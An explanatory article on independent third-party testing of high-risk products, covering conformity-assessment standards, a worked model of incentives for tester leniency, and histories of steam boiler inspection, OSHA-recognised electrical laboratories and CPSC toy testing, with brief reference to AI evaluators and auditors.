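# Independent testing of high-risk products before release, and what it teaches about testing AI models

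## What third-party testing is and why independence is hard to secure

Third-party testing is the examination of a product by a body that neither makes nor buys it. Governments rely on it to keep dangerous boilers, electrical appliances, medical implants, cars, aircraft and building materials off the market, and recent laws extend it to the developers of the most capable AI models. In many of these systems, a private firm or association tests the product under rules set by a public authority, but the product's maker chooses and pays the tester, which is then supposed to judge its own customer.

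### Who counts as a third party

This work is called conformity assessment, the general term for any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for the field, sorts assessments by who carries them out (text published by the Slovenian standards institute, SIST, 2020). A first-party assessment is done by the product's provider, a second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, and a third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The standard's term for an organisation that does such work is "conformity assessment body"; "tester" is shorter and covers laboratories, inspectors and certifiers.

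The standard classifies testers by who controls them, regardless of who employs them. A consultant who runs internal audits on a manufacturer's behalf and under its control does first-party work, even though the consultant is not part of the firm. Regulators count as second parties, because the standard treats a consumer-protection authority as a representative of users. Payment is not part of the definition, so a laboratory whose income comes entirely from one manufacturer's fees is still a third party, provided the manufacturer has no authority over it.

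### Testing, inspection, audit, certification and accreditation

A test determines one or more characteristics of a product by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory pulls a cable until it snaps and records the load. In an inspection, an inspector examines the item and decides whether it meets the requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe inspection as more subjective than testing for that reason. They add that an inspection generally supports conclusions only about the items inspected or the batch they came from.

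An auditor gathers records and other information and compares them with criteria fixed in advance, usually to assess a management system such as a factory's quality control. An audit may be useful alongside a test for products such as software, which nobody can test exhaustively. For this reason, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, notified bodies (testers that an EU member state designates to assess products under EU law) expected manufacturers of medical software to submit their whole quality system for assessment under the European Union's former device directives. The AI field makes a similar distinction between testing and auditing. An AI evaluator tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, while an AI auditor checks whether a developer or system complies with a law, standard or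 published commitment.

A test report provides evidence about whether a product meets its requirements, but the formal statement that it does is a separate step. That statement is called a declaration when the maker issues it and a certification when a third party does. Accreditation is a statement about the tester, in which a body that checks testers formally recognises it as competent and impartial. None of these statements is a legal guarantee by itself, according to a note in ISO/IEC 17000.

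### The chain from regulator to maker

In a typical regulated market, the regulator sets the requirements and decides whose test results it will accept. An accreditor examines the tester, the tester examines the product, and the maker relies on the result to sell the product. The iTeh Standards report divides the chain below the regulator into five levels of rules. The top level covers accreditors, and the bottom level covers the product or the organisation behind it. The three middle levels cover the competence testers need, how they carry out each kind of assessment, and the extra procedures they follow in particular sectors.

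The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write the main rules for testers and accreditors, and four of their standards appear in almost every testing regime.

- ISO/IEC 17025 governs testing and calibration laboratories, for which ISO/IEC (2017) set requirements of competence, impartiality and consistent operation.
- ISO/IEC 17020 governs inspection bodies, and ISO (2026) issued its third edition in March 2026.
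- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services; the edition from ISO (2012) is due for revision, and DIN's *Conformity assessment* project page lists a final draft dated 2026.
- ISO/IEC 17011 governs the accreditors, on whom ISO/IEC (2017) placed the same three requirements that laboratories face.

Accreditors must also be assessed. According to Carnahan and Phelps, they attest their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, a first-party statement, and staff from comparable bodies visit to assess them. Two international associations used to coordinate this work, one for laboratories and one for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over from both on 1 January 2026, with a single arrangement for mutual recognition. Third-party testing therefore avoids relying on the maker's word but still depends on accreditors vouching for themselves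 and each other. This provides less assurance than the word "accredited" suggests, though an accreditor at least has no stake in the sale of any one product.

### Why regulators hand the work to private testers

Delegation means that a regulator hands some of its own checking work to private individuals or firms. The arguments for it are expertise, cost, speed and trade. A specialist laboratory learns how products fail by testing those of many makers, whereas a regulator would have to build that knowledge from scratch for each new technology. The laboratory also spreads the cost of its equipment over many customers, and the industry pays the fee instead of the taxpayer. Private firms can hire more staff when applications surge, without having to wait for the next budget as an agency does. World Trade Organization rules also encourage members to accept each other's assessment results where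 they give equivalent assurance, so a maker can avoid repeating the same test in every country.

These arguments about what private testing can do assume that the regulator keeps enough skill to tell good testing from bad. An agency that outsources testing and cuts its engineers saves money but can no longer notice a failure.

Regulators do not need an outside tester for every product. Carnahan and Phelps say that a maker's own declaration is generally used where a defect would do little harm, where penalties for selling a bad product are suitable, or where the authorities can get such a product off the market. EU legislators can choose from 16 assessment procedures, called modules, which range from the maker's internal control to a notified body's verification of every item. For protective equipment such as helmets and gloves, the lowest risk category needs only the maker's own control.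 In the middle category, a notified body examines the design, and in the highest it also checks either samples of the finished goods or the maker's quality system.

Whether the law requires a test affects both makers' incentives and which products get tested. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* lists several grounds for third-party testing in the US, including market demand, high risk, legal requirement and a maker's wish to give users more confidence. Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances, is a voluntary programme, but makers must obtain independent certification to use the label. Large buyers may refuse suppliers who lack a certified quality system, so certification can be a condition of doing business even when no law requires it. US law does require independent testing of children's products.

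A maker that volunteers for testing wants credibility, so a certificate from a tester known to be lenient is worth little to it. A maker that is legally required to test needs a valid pass before it can sell its product. If the regulator treats passes from all approved testers as equal, a lenient tester's pass meets that requirement as well as a strict one's, and it may come sooner and cost less. Compulsory testing therefore needs more supervision of testers than voluntary testing does, because makers have less reason to choose a strict tester.

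### Independence, impartiality and competence

ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, and competence is the ability to get the answer right. A university laboratory with no tie to industry may be independent and impartial but misread an unfamiliar standard because it lacks competence. A manufacturer's own engineer may know a braking system better than any outsider and report its faults faithfully, but is not independent. A separately owned, technically excellent laboratory may soften its findings to get next year's contract, and this lack of impartiality would not show on paper.

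The formal vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, did not define independence or impartiality until its 2020 edition. The older definition of accreditation, which Carnahan and Phelps quote, covered only a tester's competence to carry out specific tasks. The current definition adds impartiality and consistent operation.

The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 treats impartiality and independence separately. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) explains that every inspection body must be impartial, but that there are now two grades of independence, Type A and Type non-A, instead of three. Inspection bodies worldwide have three years to move to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, guidance from the British accreditor UKAS.

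NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a comparison of the two editions by Australia's accreditor, sets out the independence clauses. A Type A body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or competing ones. It may not share owners, board appointees or senior managers with a company that does, unless those people cannot influence inspections. A Type non-A body may belong to the maker, as long as the company separates inspection from its other work and, in general, no one inspects items they designed, built or serviced. An in-house department can therefore hold the same accreditation as an outside firm, but as a Type non-A body.

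These rules are mostly about ownership and control. The standard has fewer rules about money. An inspection body must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality, and it must not pay its inspection staff in a way that influences results. The second rule prohibits a bonus for each pass, but it doesn't address the firm's overall revenue, which still depends on whether clients hire it again. One Type A condition is broader and forbids any link to a maker that could let the maker influence the outcome. An accreditor might interpret that clause to cover heavy dependence on a single client, although the clause's own example is a contract that gives the maker control.

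### Five questions about any testing regime

Industries differ in who chooses the tester, who pays, what the tester may see, who receives the results, and who checks the tester. Each of these can bias a result without anyone telling an outright lie.

Letting makers choose their tester can weaken certification even when every tester is honest. Suppose ten laboratories differ slightly and sincerely in how strictly they read a standard. If makers are free to choose, the lenient laboratories will take customers from the strict ones, and the average certificate will grow weaker although no laboratory has changed its practice. Two of the EU modules explicitly provide for a notified body "chosen by the manufacturer". *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns that such a "race to the bottom"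 can produce unfounded certificates and also destroy trust in sound ones.

A maker that chooses and pays its tester can exert undue influence, meaning pressure to change, hide or soften a result. It rarely needs to make an explicit threat when both sides know that the contract comes up for renewal. However, paying for testing can be separated from choosing the tester. If makers pay a levy into a common fund and the regulator uses it to hire testers, the industry still bears the cost, but no maker can reward or punish a particular tester.

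Even a determined tester is limited by what they can examine. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord but not the heating element. A perfect test against that standard would reveal nothing about the heating element. The choice of sample can also limit what a test shows, because a maker who selects the specimen can send a good one. A notified body's approval covers that specimen and its design, so another procedure has to establish that the factory's later output matches.

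Under ISO/IEC 17020, as NATA sets out, an inspection body must keep what it learns confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law or a contract provides otherwise. Where no law requires disclosure, a maker can withhold a bad report and commission another. If a defective product has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test, it will get at least one pass from three laboratories working independently and honestly about 49% of the time. A regulator who receives only that pass cannot know about the other two tests. The US Federal Communications Commission partly guards against this by requiring the private bodies that certify radio transmitters for it to check further samples, obtained from suppliers or the market, and report the results to the commission every year.

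Different ways of supervising testers catch different problems. An accreditor looks mainly at procedures, equipment and staff, so it can miss a single false report from a well-run laboratory. In a back-check, someone else repeats a tester's measurement to see whether the tester reported it truthfully. Market surveillance, the official checking of products already on sale, can expose a bad certificate. Problems found in these ways have to be acted on, and RTAU cite the removal of a poorly performing certifier as an example of how a system learns. They also note that setting accreditation requirements too high keeps out new firms with better methods. It would also leave the regulator with fewer testers to replace one that has to be removed.

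### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, a tester who cares only about money receives $100,000 a year from a maker and would normally keep the client for five more years, so the relationship is worth $500,000. The maker's product deserves to fail. Failing it raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, so the expected loss from an honest grade is 0.60 × $500,000, or $300,000. A tester who passes the product instead has a 2% chance of being caught and penalized $5 million, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000, which is $200,000 less than the expected loss from honesty.

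In general, a false pass pays whenever

*d* × *F* > *q* × *P*

where *d* is the added chance of losing the client after a failing grade, *F* the future fees at stake, *q* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty. The usual remedies each work on one of these terms.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from an honest fail | Expected loss from a false pass | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker chooses the tester, little checking | $300,000 | $100,000 | False pass |
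| Regulator assigns testers; a fail adds 5 points to the risk of losing the work | $25,000 | $100,000 | Honest fail |
| Back-checks raise detection to 10% | $300,000 | $500,000 | Honest fail |
| Penalty rises to $20 million | $300,000 | $400,000 | Honest fail |

When the maker cannot choose who tests its next product, *d* falls and the tester loses little by giving a failing grade. Once *d* is below 20 points, the tester loses less by reporting honestly than by reporting dishonestly. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported differently under a reform that included random assignment.

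Back-checks raise *q*, the chance that a false pass is caught. If a second team repeats one report in ten and catches four in five of the false passes it rechecks, *q* rises from 2% to 10%, above the break-even point of 6%. The regulator doesn't need to repeat most of the work, but the tester must not know in advance which reports will be repeated.

If detection stays at 2%, the penalty has to exceed $15 million before honesty pays. But a firm cannot lose more than it has. If the tester's assets come to $3 million, the expected loss from a false pass is $60,000 whether the fine is $5 million or $50 million. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 now requires an inspection body to analyse the risks of its work, estimate its liabilities and hold insurance or reserves to match. Insurance ensures that there is money for the victims, but it also takes the loss off the tester unless the insurer monitors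 the tester's conduct or raises its premium.

Three partial reforms can succeed together even though each would fail alone. If the added risk of losing the client is cut to 40 percentage points, detection is raised to 3% and the penalty is set at $7 million, the expected penalty is $210,000, which exceeds the $200,000 expected loss from losing the client.

The model leaves out reputation, which could push a tester toward either strictness or leniency. If exposure also drove away ten other clients worth $500,000 each, the cost of exposure would double to $10 million and the expected loss from a false pass would double to $200,000, still less than the cost of honesty. But a reputation for strictness may drive away other makers who have heard about the failing grade. Which effect is larger depends on whether those who choose testers want a trustworthy certificate or merely a valid one.

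The calculation also leaves out professional norms. Many engineers would refuse to sign a false report at any price, and a licence or a professional body can strengthen their resolve. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the pressure on testers, but not how many give in to it.

It also assumes that the tester knows the right answer. Measurements vary, so even a competent laboratory acting in good faith will sometimes pass a bad product. If testers are punished for every wrong pass but never for a wrong fail, they will learn to reject sound products, an effect the table leaves out. Given this variation, a single disagreement between a tester and a back-check proves little, but a long run of errors that all favour the client is much harder to put down to chance.

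## Steam boilers: from fee-paid inspectors to public codes

Steam boilers were among the first products that governments required owners to have inspected by outsiders. A boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel to produce high-pressure steam. If the plates are weak, the water runs low or someone weighs down the safety valve, the vessel can burst and throw scalding steam and iron across a boat or factory.

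America's worst boiler explosions happened on the steamboats of the Mississippi and Ohio rivers. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and five more states followed within a decade. But each law covered only travel within one state, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* points out, so it was almost useless on rivers that crossed several. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, and by July Congress had passed the first federal safety law for a private industry.

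### Five dollars an inspection

The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* had the local federal judge appoint inspectors when a boat's owner or master applied. The inspectors had to be skilled, swear to act impartially and have no interest in the manufacture of engines or boilers. They were to examine the boilers every six months, and the owner paid each of them $5 per examination.

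The certificate recorded the boilers' age and whether the inspector thought they were "sound and fit for use". The law specified no test or pressure limit. The inspector gave both copies to the owner, who took one to the customs collector to get a licence and posted the other on board. The law did not require an inspector to report a boiler he had refused, and the owner was free to try another inspector.

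Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an economic history of the steamboat laws, say these inspections were often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. The $5 fee was the inspectors' only income from the work, so a strict inspector risked losing that income. Langlois and colleagues also consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test, so changing how inspectors were paid would not have been enough to make the inspections effective.

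Few people on the rivers understood why boilers burst. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had run experiments with federal money from 1831 to 1836, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. Its team showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, and disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and most steamboat engineers, some of whom had trained for just three months, never heard of it.

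The 1838 law also relied on the courts. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and careless crew members faced up to ten years in prison if someone died. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. One reform bill in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln would have required two "disinterested witnesses" at each inspection, but the owner would have paid them too.

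### Salaried inspectors and a pressure test

The U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers in August 1852. In each of the main ports, the customs collector, the district judge and a supervising inspector chose one inspector of hulls and one of boilers, subject to the Treasury Secretary's approval. These inspectors drew fixed salaries of $200 to $2,000 a year, depending on the district. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, depending on the vessel's tonnage, but the money went to the Treasury. An inspector who took any other fee lost his office and could go to prison for six months.

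The law replaced the inspector's opinion with a pressure test. Every year, inspectors filled each boiler with water and pumped up the pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a weak boiler leaks or splits under this hydrostatic test without the violence of a steam explosion. High-pressure boilers had to withstand one and a half times their working pressure. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler of standard size and thickness. Until then there had been no limit, according to a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, and crews who did not want to lose a race hung extra weight on the safety valves. Inspectors could now put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach.

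Congress also made it harder for owners to hide a failed inspection or seek approval from another board. Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give their reasons in writing, and no other board could inspect the vessel until the owner had fixed the defects. The owner could appeal to the supervising inspector. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the local boards and report negligent ones to the Treasury. Inspectors also examined boats between the annual tests and licensed the engineers and pilots. A licensed engineer who failed to point out a defect to inspectors lost his licence, which gave them a source of information that owners could not easily suppress.

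Paying inspectors a salary removed one motive for leniency but did not make them strict. In 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that New York's new officials were too easy on owners. According to the magazine, the chief inspector replied that his men had done all they could and that the act exempted many vessels, including ferries and tugs. Boats without passengers stayed under the old inspection system until 1871, when the U.S. Congress extended the licence condition to all steam vessels. Scientific American also noted that, after one explosion, the inspectors could revoke the engineer's licence but had no authority over the captain or the mate, who did not need licences.

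### Deaths before and after 1852

The main history of these laws, John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), describes how an unregulated system failed and gave way to increasingly enlightened federal regulation. Langlois and colleagues tested that account with new estimates of explosions, deaths and miles travelled on the western rivers. The totals below are their accident rates multiplied by their mileage.

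| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843–47 | 10 | 81 | 75 |
| 1848–52 | 14 | 180 | 106 |
| 1853–60 | 6 | 72 | 28 |

Explosions killed 899 people in the five years up to 1852 and 578 in the eight years after, although traffic had grown considerably. The death rate per mile fell by 74%. But the years just before the law were unusually bad, as is often the case when legislatures act. Compared with 1843–47, the rate fell by 63%.

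The risk had also been falling for decades. Boat builders had adopted better gauges and a separate pump, called the "doctor", that kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. To separate the laws' effects from this trend, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. The 1852 law was associated with a drop of about 65% in explosions per mile, and this effect disappeared when they moved the start date earlier. When they projected the old trend forward, actual explosions per mile were 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, so part of the law's effect may have been to hasten improvements that were coming anyway.

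These estimates are fairly good evidence that the 1852 law as a whole saved lives. They can't separate the effects of inspectors' salaries, pressure tests and licensed engineers, because all three were introduced together. Langlois and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the hydrostatic pressure test. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their regressions don't include a measure of research.

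The death counts are uncertain. Langlois and colleagues put the *Moselle*'s death toll at 151, while White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, gives 81. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the act, about three times what the western-river series implies for all of 1852. Explosions elsewhere in the country could account for some of the difference.

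### Inspection by associations and insurers

In Britain, explosions of boilers on land killed 486 people in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, according to parliamentary inquiry figures cited in Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. The engineer William Fairbairn persuaded manufacturers to set up what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association in 1855, partly, as he admitted, to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. The association's inspectors wrote a report for the owner but could only advise, and the association lost nothing if a boiler they had inspected blew up.

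Some steam users wanted more than advice, and from 1859 new companies sold them inspection together with insurance. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it was losing business, and in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

In 1866, engineers and businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which combined inspection and insurance from the start. At the time, a boiler exploded about every four days in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2023). HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* explains that the insurance was meant both to encourage owners to accept inspection and to guarantee that the inspection was good. By HSB's own account, its "Hartford Standards" soon served as specifications for building and maintaining boilers.

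German boiler owners also formed inspection societies. Owners in Baden set one up in 1866, after a boiler explosion at a Mannheim brewery the year before, and others followed across the country. In an early case of delegation, a Prussian law of 1872 made regular inspection compulsory but allowed the state to exempt members of a recognised association, whose own engineers inspected the boilers instead. Each association generally kept to its own region, so owners had little chance to choose a lenient one. The associations later took on lifts, vehicles and electrical equipment, and in the 1930s they became the Technische Überwachungsvereine (technical inspection associations), or TÜV. One of their descendants, TÜV Rheinland, later certified the quality system of a French company that made defective breast implants.

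### What an insurer has at stake

A tester paid by fees loses money from a false pass only if someone catches and punishes it. An insurer that passes a dangerous boiler has to pay if the boiler bursts, even if no regulator proves that the inspection was bad. The insurer also sees claims from many boilers, so it can learn which designs fail and refuse to cover them.

How much this helps depends on the size of the policy. Suppose a defect adds one percentage point to the chance of an explosion each year. On a £5,000 policy, the insurer can expect to lose £50 a year by ignoring the defect, so a careful inspection is well worth its cost. On a £100 policy, the expected loss is £1, less than the 30 shillings (£1.50) the Manchester association charged for a year's inspections. Bartrip found that British owners often bought policies of about £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and that insurers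 with so little at risk sometimes did not inspect.

The insurer also had no financial reason to prevent harm that its policy did not cover. For much of the century, the prevailing legal view was that insuring a firm against liability to the public was against public policy, and injured workers rarely won damages from their employers. An explosion at Batley in Yorkshire killed sixteen people and did £3,000 of damage. An insurer covering only the property would have paid nothing for the deaths.

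Competition for premiums weakened inspections further. A proper internal examination required shutting the boiler down, and many owners did not want to lose the output. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company told Parliament that when owners would not stop a boiler, his firm had to give up the policy or settle for a more limited external examination. The company's chairman said it could refuse to renew a policy but had no power to condemn a boiler. He knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use after his firm stopped insuring them, some with disastrous results.

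Voluntary inspection also missed most boilers. Hiller estimated in 1870 that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, which Bartrip puts at under 20% of the total. Witnesses suggested that the owners who paid for inspection were the careful ones, so the good safety record of inspected boilers may be due as much to the owners as to the inspectors.

The private bodies nevertheless fought compulsory inspection. Insurers lobbied members of Parliament against an 1869 bill, which its sponsors withdrew, and a committee member of the Manchester association chaired the inquiry that rejected compulsory inspection in 1871. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for official investigations after an explosion. Deaths from boiler explosions fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 41 a year between 1878 and 1885, while the use of steam grew. Bartrip lists private inspection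 among the possible causes, along with mild steel, better riveting and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880, but no one has separated their effects.

### From company standards to legal codes

By the 1890s American boiler makers wanted common rules. An industry convention in St. Louis unanimously adopted uniform specifications in October 1898, according to an account in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes. According to the same account, the existing laws were antiquated and the federal steamboat inspectors made arbitrary rulings. Congress had written plate thicknesses and pressures into the 1852 statute, and such numbers become outdated as materials improve. The new specifications were easier to revise, but no one had to follow them.

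On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Investigators blamed a hidden crack in a lap seam, a joint in which one plate overlaps the next under a row of rivets. The overlap keeps the boiler from being perfectly round, so the joint flexes whenever the pressure changes, and a crack can grow under the overlap where an inspector cannot see it. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, says that only X-rays or cutting a notch in the seam will reliably find these cracks. Changing who paid the inspector would not have solved that problem. The remedy was to restrict the design, and the magazine says the modern American code bars lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure service.

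In 1907 Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules, led by the state's chief inspector and made up of boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers. Its rules on design and construction had the force of law. Other states began to write their own rules, and a boiler built legally for one state could be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, appointed a committee in 1911 to draft a common code and published the first edition in 1915. States and cities gave the code legal force by adopting it into their own rules, and ASME could revise it without waiting for a legislature.

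Even with a common code, each state still had to decide whether to trust another state's inspectors. In 1919 chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which gives qualified inspectors a commission that other member jurisdictions can recognise. It also registers boilers, so an official in one state can trace the paperwork for a boiler built in another.

Many of the inspectors who hold these commissions work for insurance companies. When a boiler is in use, its insurer's inspector can often do the legally required inspection and report to the state, which can order an unsafe boiler out of service, a power the British insurers lacked. For a new boiler, the manufacturer contracts with an authorised inspection agency, often an insurer, whose inspector checks the work and signs the report. The manufacturer chooses and pays the agency, which may never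 insure that particular boiler and so has less to lose if it explodes. But the inspector risks losing the commission, which is required to do this work for any agency.

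## Electrical goods and toys: two legal definitions of an independent laboratory

American law has more than one definition of an independent laboratory. For electrical and fire-safety equipment in workplaces, the laboratory must be "completely independent" of the equipment's maker. For toys and other children's products, a maker may own the laboratory that tests its goods if it protects the laboratory's staff from pressure.

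### From two named laboratories to a recognised category

The electrical rules grew out of fire insurance. In 1893 insurers sent an electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, and the next year he opened a small testing laboratory there with insurers' money. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers paid for fire damage, so, like boiler insurers, they had a reason to want strict tests. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, and UL came to depend on the firms whose products it judged. A second laboratory, Factory Mutual, belonged to a group of insurers that covered factories.

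The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, took many of its first rules from private fire and electrical codes. Twenty-three provisions named UL or Factory Mutual, two testing laboratories, according to the Federal Register (1988) notice in which OSHA rewrote them. Two provisions gave the laboratories as examples, eight used them to define "approved" equipment, and thirteen, by OSHA's reading, allowed no other laboratory. For example, a vehicle carrying explosives could carry only fire extinguishers that one of the two had listed or approved.

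OSHA had issued a procedure for accrediting other laboratories in 1973 but never used it, partly because of the cost, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath*. MET, a Baltimore laboratory shut out of this work, sued. In 1983 OSHA settled by promising to develop a rule that didn't name the two laboratories, and the following January it conceded that it had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly". MET had to sue again in 1987 before a judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish the rule.

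Only a contractors' association objected to changing the old arrangement, warning that the public relied on familiar labels and could find new ones confusing. UL's representative told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named," and Factory Mutual's representative said many other laboratories were qualified.

### How OSHA recognises a laboratory

The 1988 rule replaced the two names with a category, the "nationally recognized testing laboratory". The current text, eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, requires a laboratory to have suitable equipment and trained staff for each kind of product it wants to approve. The laboratory must also inspect production runs at the factory, check in the field that makers are using its mark properly, and have a fair system for handling complaints.

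The laboratory must be independent of the equipment's manufacturers and vendors, and of the employers who use it. OSHA included employers because they are legally required to use only approved equipment, and an employer with its own laboratory could otherwise approve its own machinery.

OSHA gave two reasons for requiring laboratories to be independent. Its own staff would take no part in the laboratories' decisions, and fire and electrical authorities had long required outside testing. It added that the requirement was no criticism of company laboratories and applied only to the 23 provisions. OSHA did not present evidence that company laboratories had passed dangerous equipment. A laboratory can count as "completely independent" and still depend financially on the maker, which picks the laboratory and pays its fees.

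A laboratory that wants recognition applies to OSHA, which reviews its documents and visits if necessary. OSHA publishes a preliminary finding, allows at least 30 days for public comment, during which rival laboratories can object, and then decides. Recognition covers only specified equipment and lasts five years. After the first renewal, a laboratory may certify its own continuing compliance instead of applying again. This is a surprisingly light check, since these laboratories exist because makers' own assurances are not enough.

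Laboratories pay OSHA in advance for the full cost of reviewing applications and auditing sites. If a laboratory refuses to pay for an audit, OSHA begins to revoke its recognition. These fees don't create the conflict of interest that makers' payments to laboratories do, because a laboratory cannot switch to a more lenient agency for its recognition.

OSHA recognised even UL only temporarily, for five years from June 1988, after which UL had to apply for renewal and open its facilities to reviewers, according to the Federal Register (1995). OSHA can also withdraw recognition, as it did from Applied Research Laboratories in February 2008, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008).

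### Competition between laboratories

The rule opened the market. OSHA notices from 2019 deal with UL, MET, the Swiss-based group SGS and TÜV Rheinland, a descendant of the German boiler associations. Makers can now look for a laboratory that is cheaper or faster, but also for one that will pass their products more easily.

Common test standards limit how far laboratories can compete by being lenient. At the time of the 1988 rule, UL had developed most of the standards in use, so its new competitors largely tested against UL's standards. A laboratory that wants to change a pass-fail criterion must tell OSHA, certify that the new version is at least as effective, and supply its data. OSHA can refuse the change.

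Laboratories still have room for judgement. In the 1980s they acknowledged that their practices differed slightly, and OSHA accepted this because the laboratories said their results fell within an acceptable range. New products may have no settled standard. The criteria for recognition don't require a laboratory that fails a product to report the failure to OSHA or to the next laboratory that tests it.

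The best way to find out whether competition has weakened the tests would be to buy approved products and retest them. OSHA said in 1988 that it might do this in future. The services it now charges laboratories for are application reviews and site audits. The 1988 rule clearly widened the choice of laboratories, but without systematic retesting, its effect on strictness is unknown.

### Lead paint and the 2008 law

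Third-party testing of children's products became compulsory in the United States after recalls of toys with lead paint. The country banned lead paint on toys in the 1970s, but makers could vouch for their own compliance. In June 2007 the toy company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million wooden Thomas & Friends railway toys because of lead paint. In August Mattel recalled almost a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States for the same reason. A Chinese contractor had used paint from an unapproved supplier, and Mattel's own checks had not caught it in time.

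Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act a year later. It covers products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under. Before selling one, the maker or importer must certify that it meets the safety rules, based on tests by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted for those tests. According to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), lead is now limited to 100 parts per million in accessible parts and 90 in paint. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, and the maker, not the laboratory, signs the certificate.

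The law also allowed the CPSC to accredit laboratories itself, but officials told GAO that this would have taken too much money and staff. The CPSC instead relies on accreditors in the international mutual-recognition system and checks a laboratory's paperwork every two years. OSHA encourages accreditation but assesses laboratories itself.

In September 2025 the CPSC accepted 702 laboratories, of which 606 were independent, 59 government-owned and 37 "firewalled", meaning a maker owned or controlled them.

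A laboratory needs firewalled status only if it intends to test its owner's products to support their certificates. A toy company's laboratory that tests only other companies' toys can therefore count as independent, even though it is judging the products of its owner's competitors. The strictest grade of inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020 could not have such an owner.

Government laboratories must meet five conditions, which CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) traces to the statute. Two of them are that makers must be free, where practicable, to choose a laboratory the government does not own, and that the government must not favour its own laboratory over competitors. Congress had reason to worry about foreign governments' laboratories. In fiscal year 2024, 98% of the dolls, toys and games sold in the United States were imports, and 83% of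 those came from China.

### What a firewall requires

The CPSC can accept a firewalled laboratory only if it finds that using the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures that protect its results from undue influence by the maker. It must notify the CPSC immediately of any attempt to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such attempts to the CPSC in confidence.

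The application has to show how this works in practice. Under 16 CFR 1112, it must include copies of the laboratory's policies, evidence of staff training, and organisation charts showing who reports to whom in the laboratory and the company that owns it. A CPSC committee reviews the file, and staff look for links between the laboratory and products that have broken safety rules. The commissioners then vote. In 2010 they approved four firewalled laboratories by five votes to none. Since August 2025 the commission has had only one member, its acting chairman, so no other commissioner can question or outvote him.

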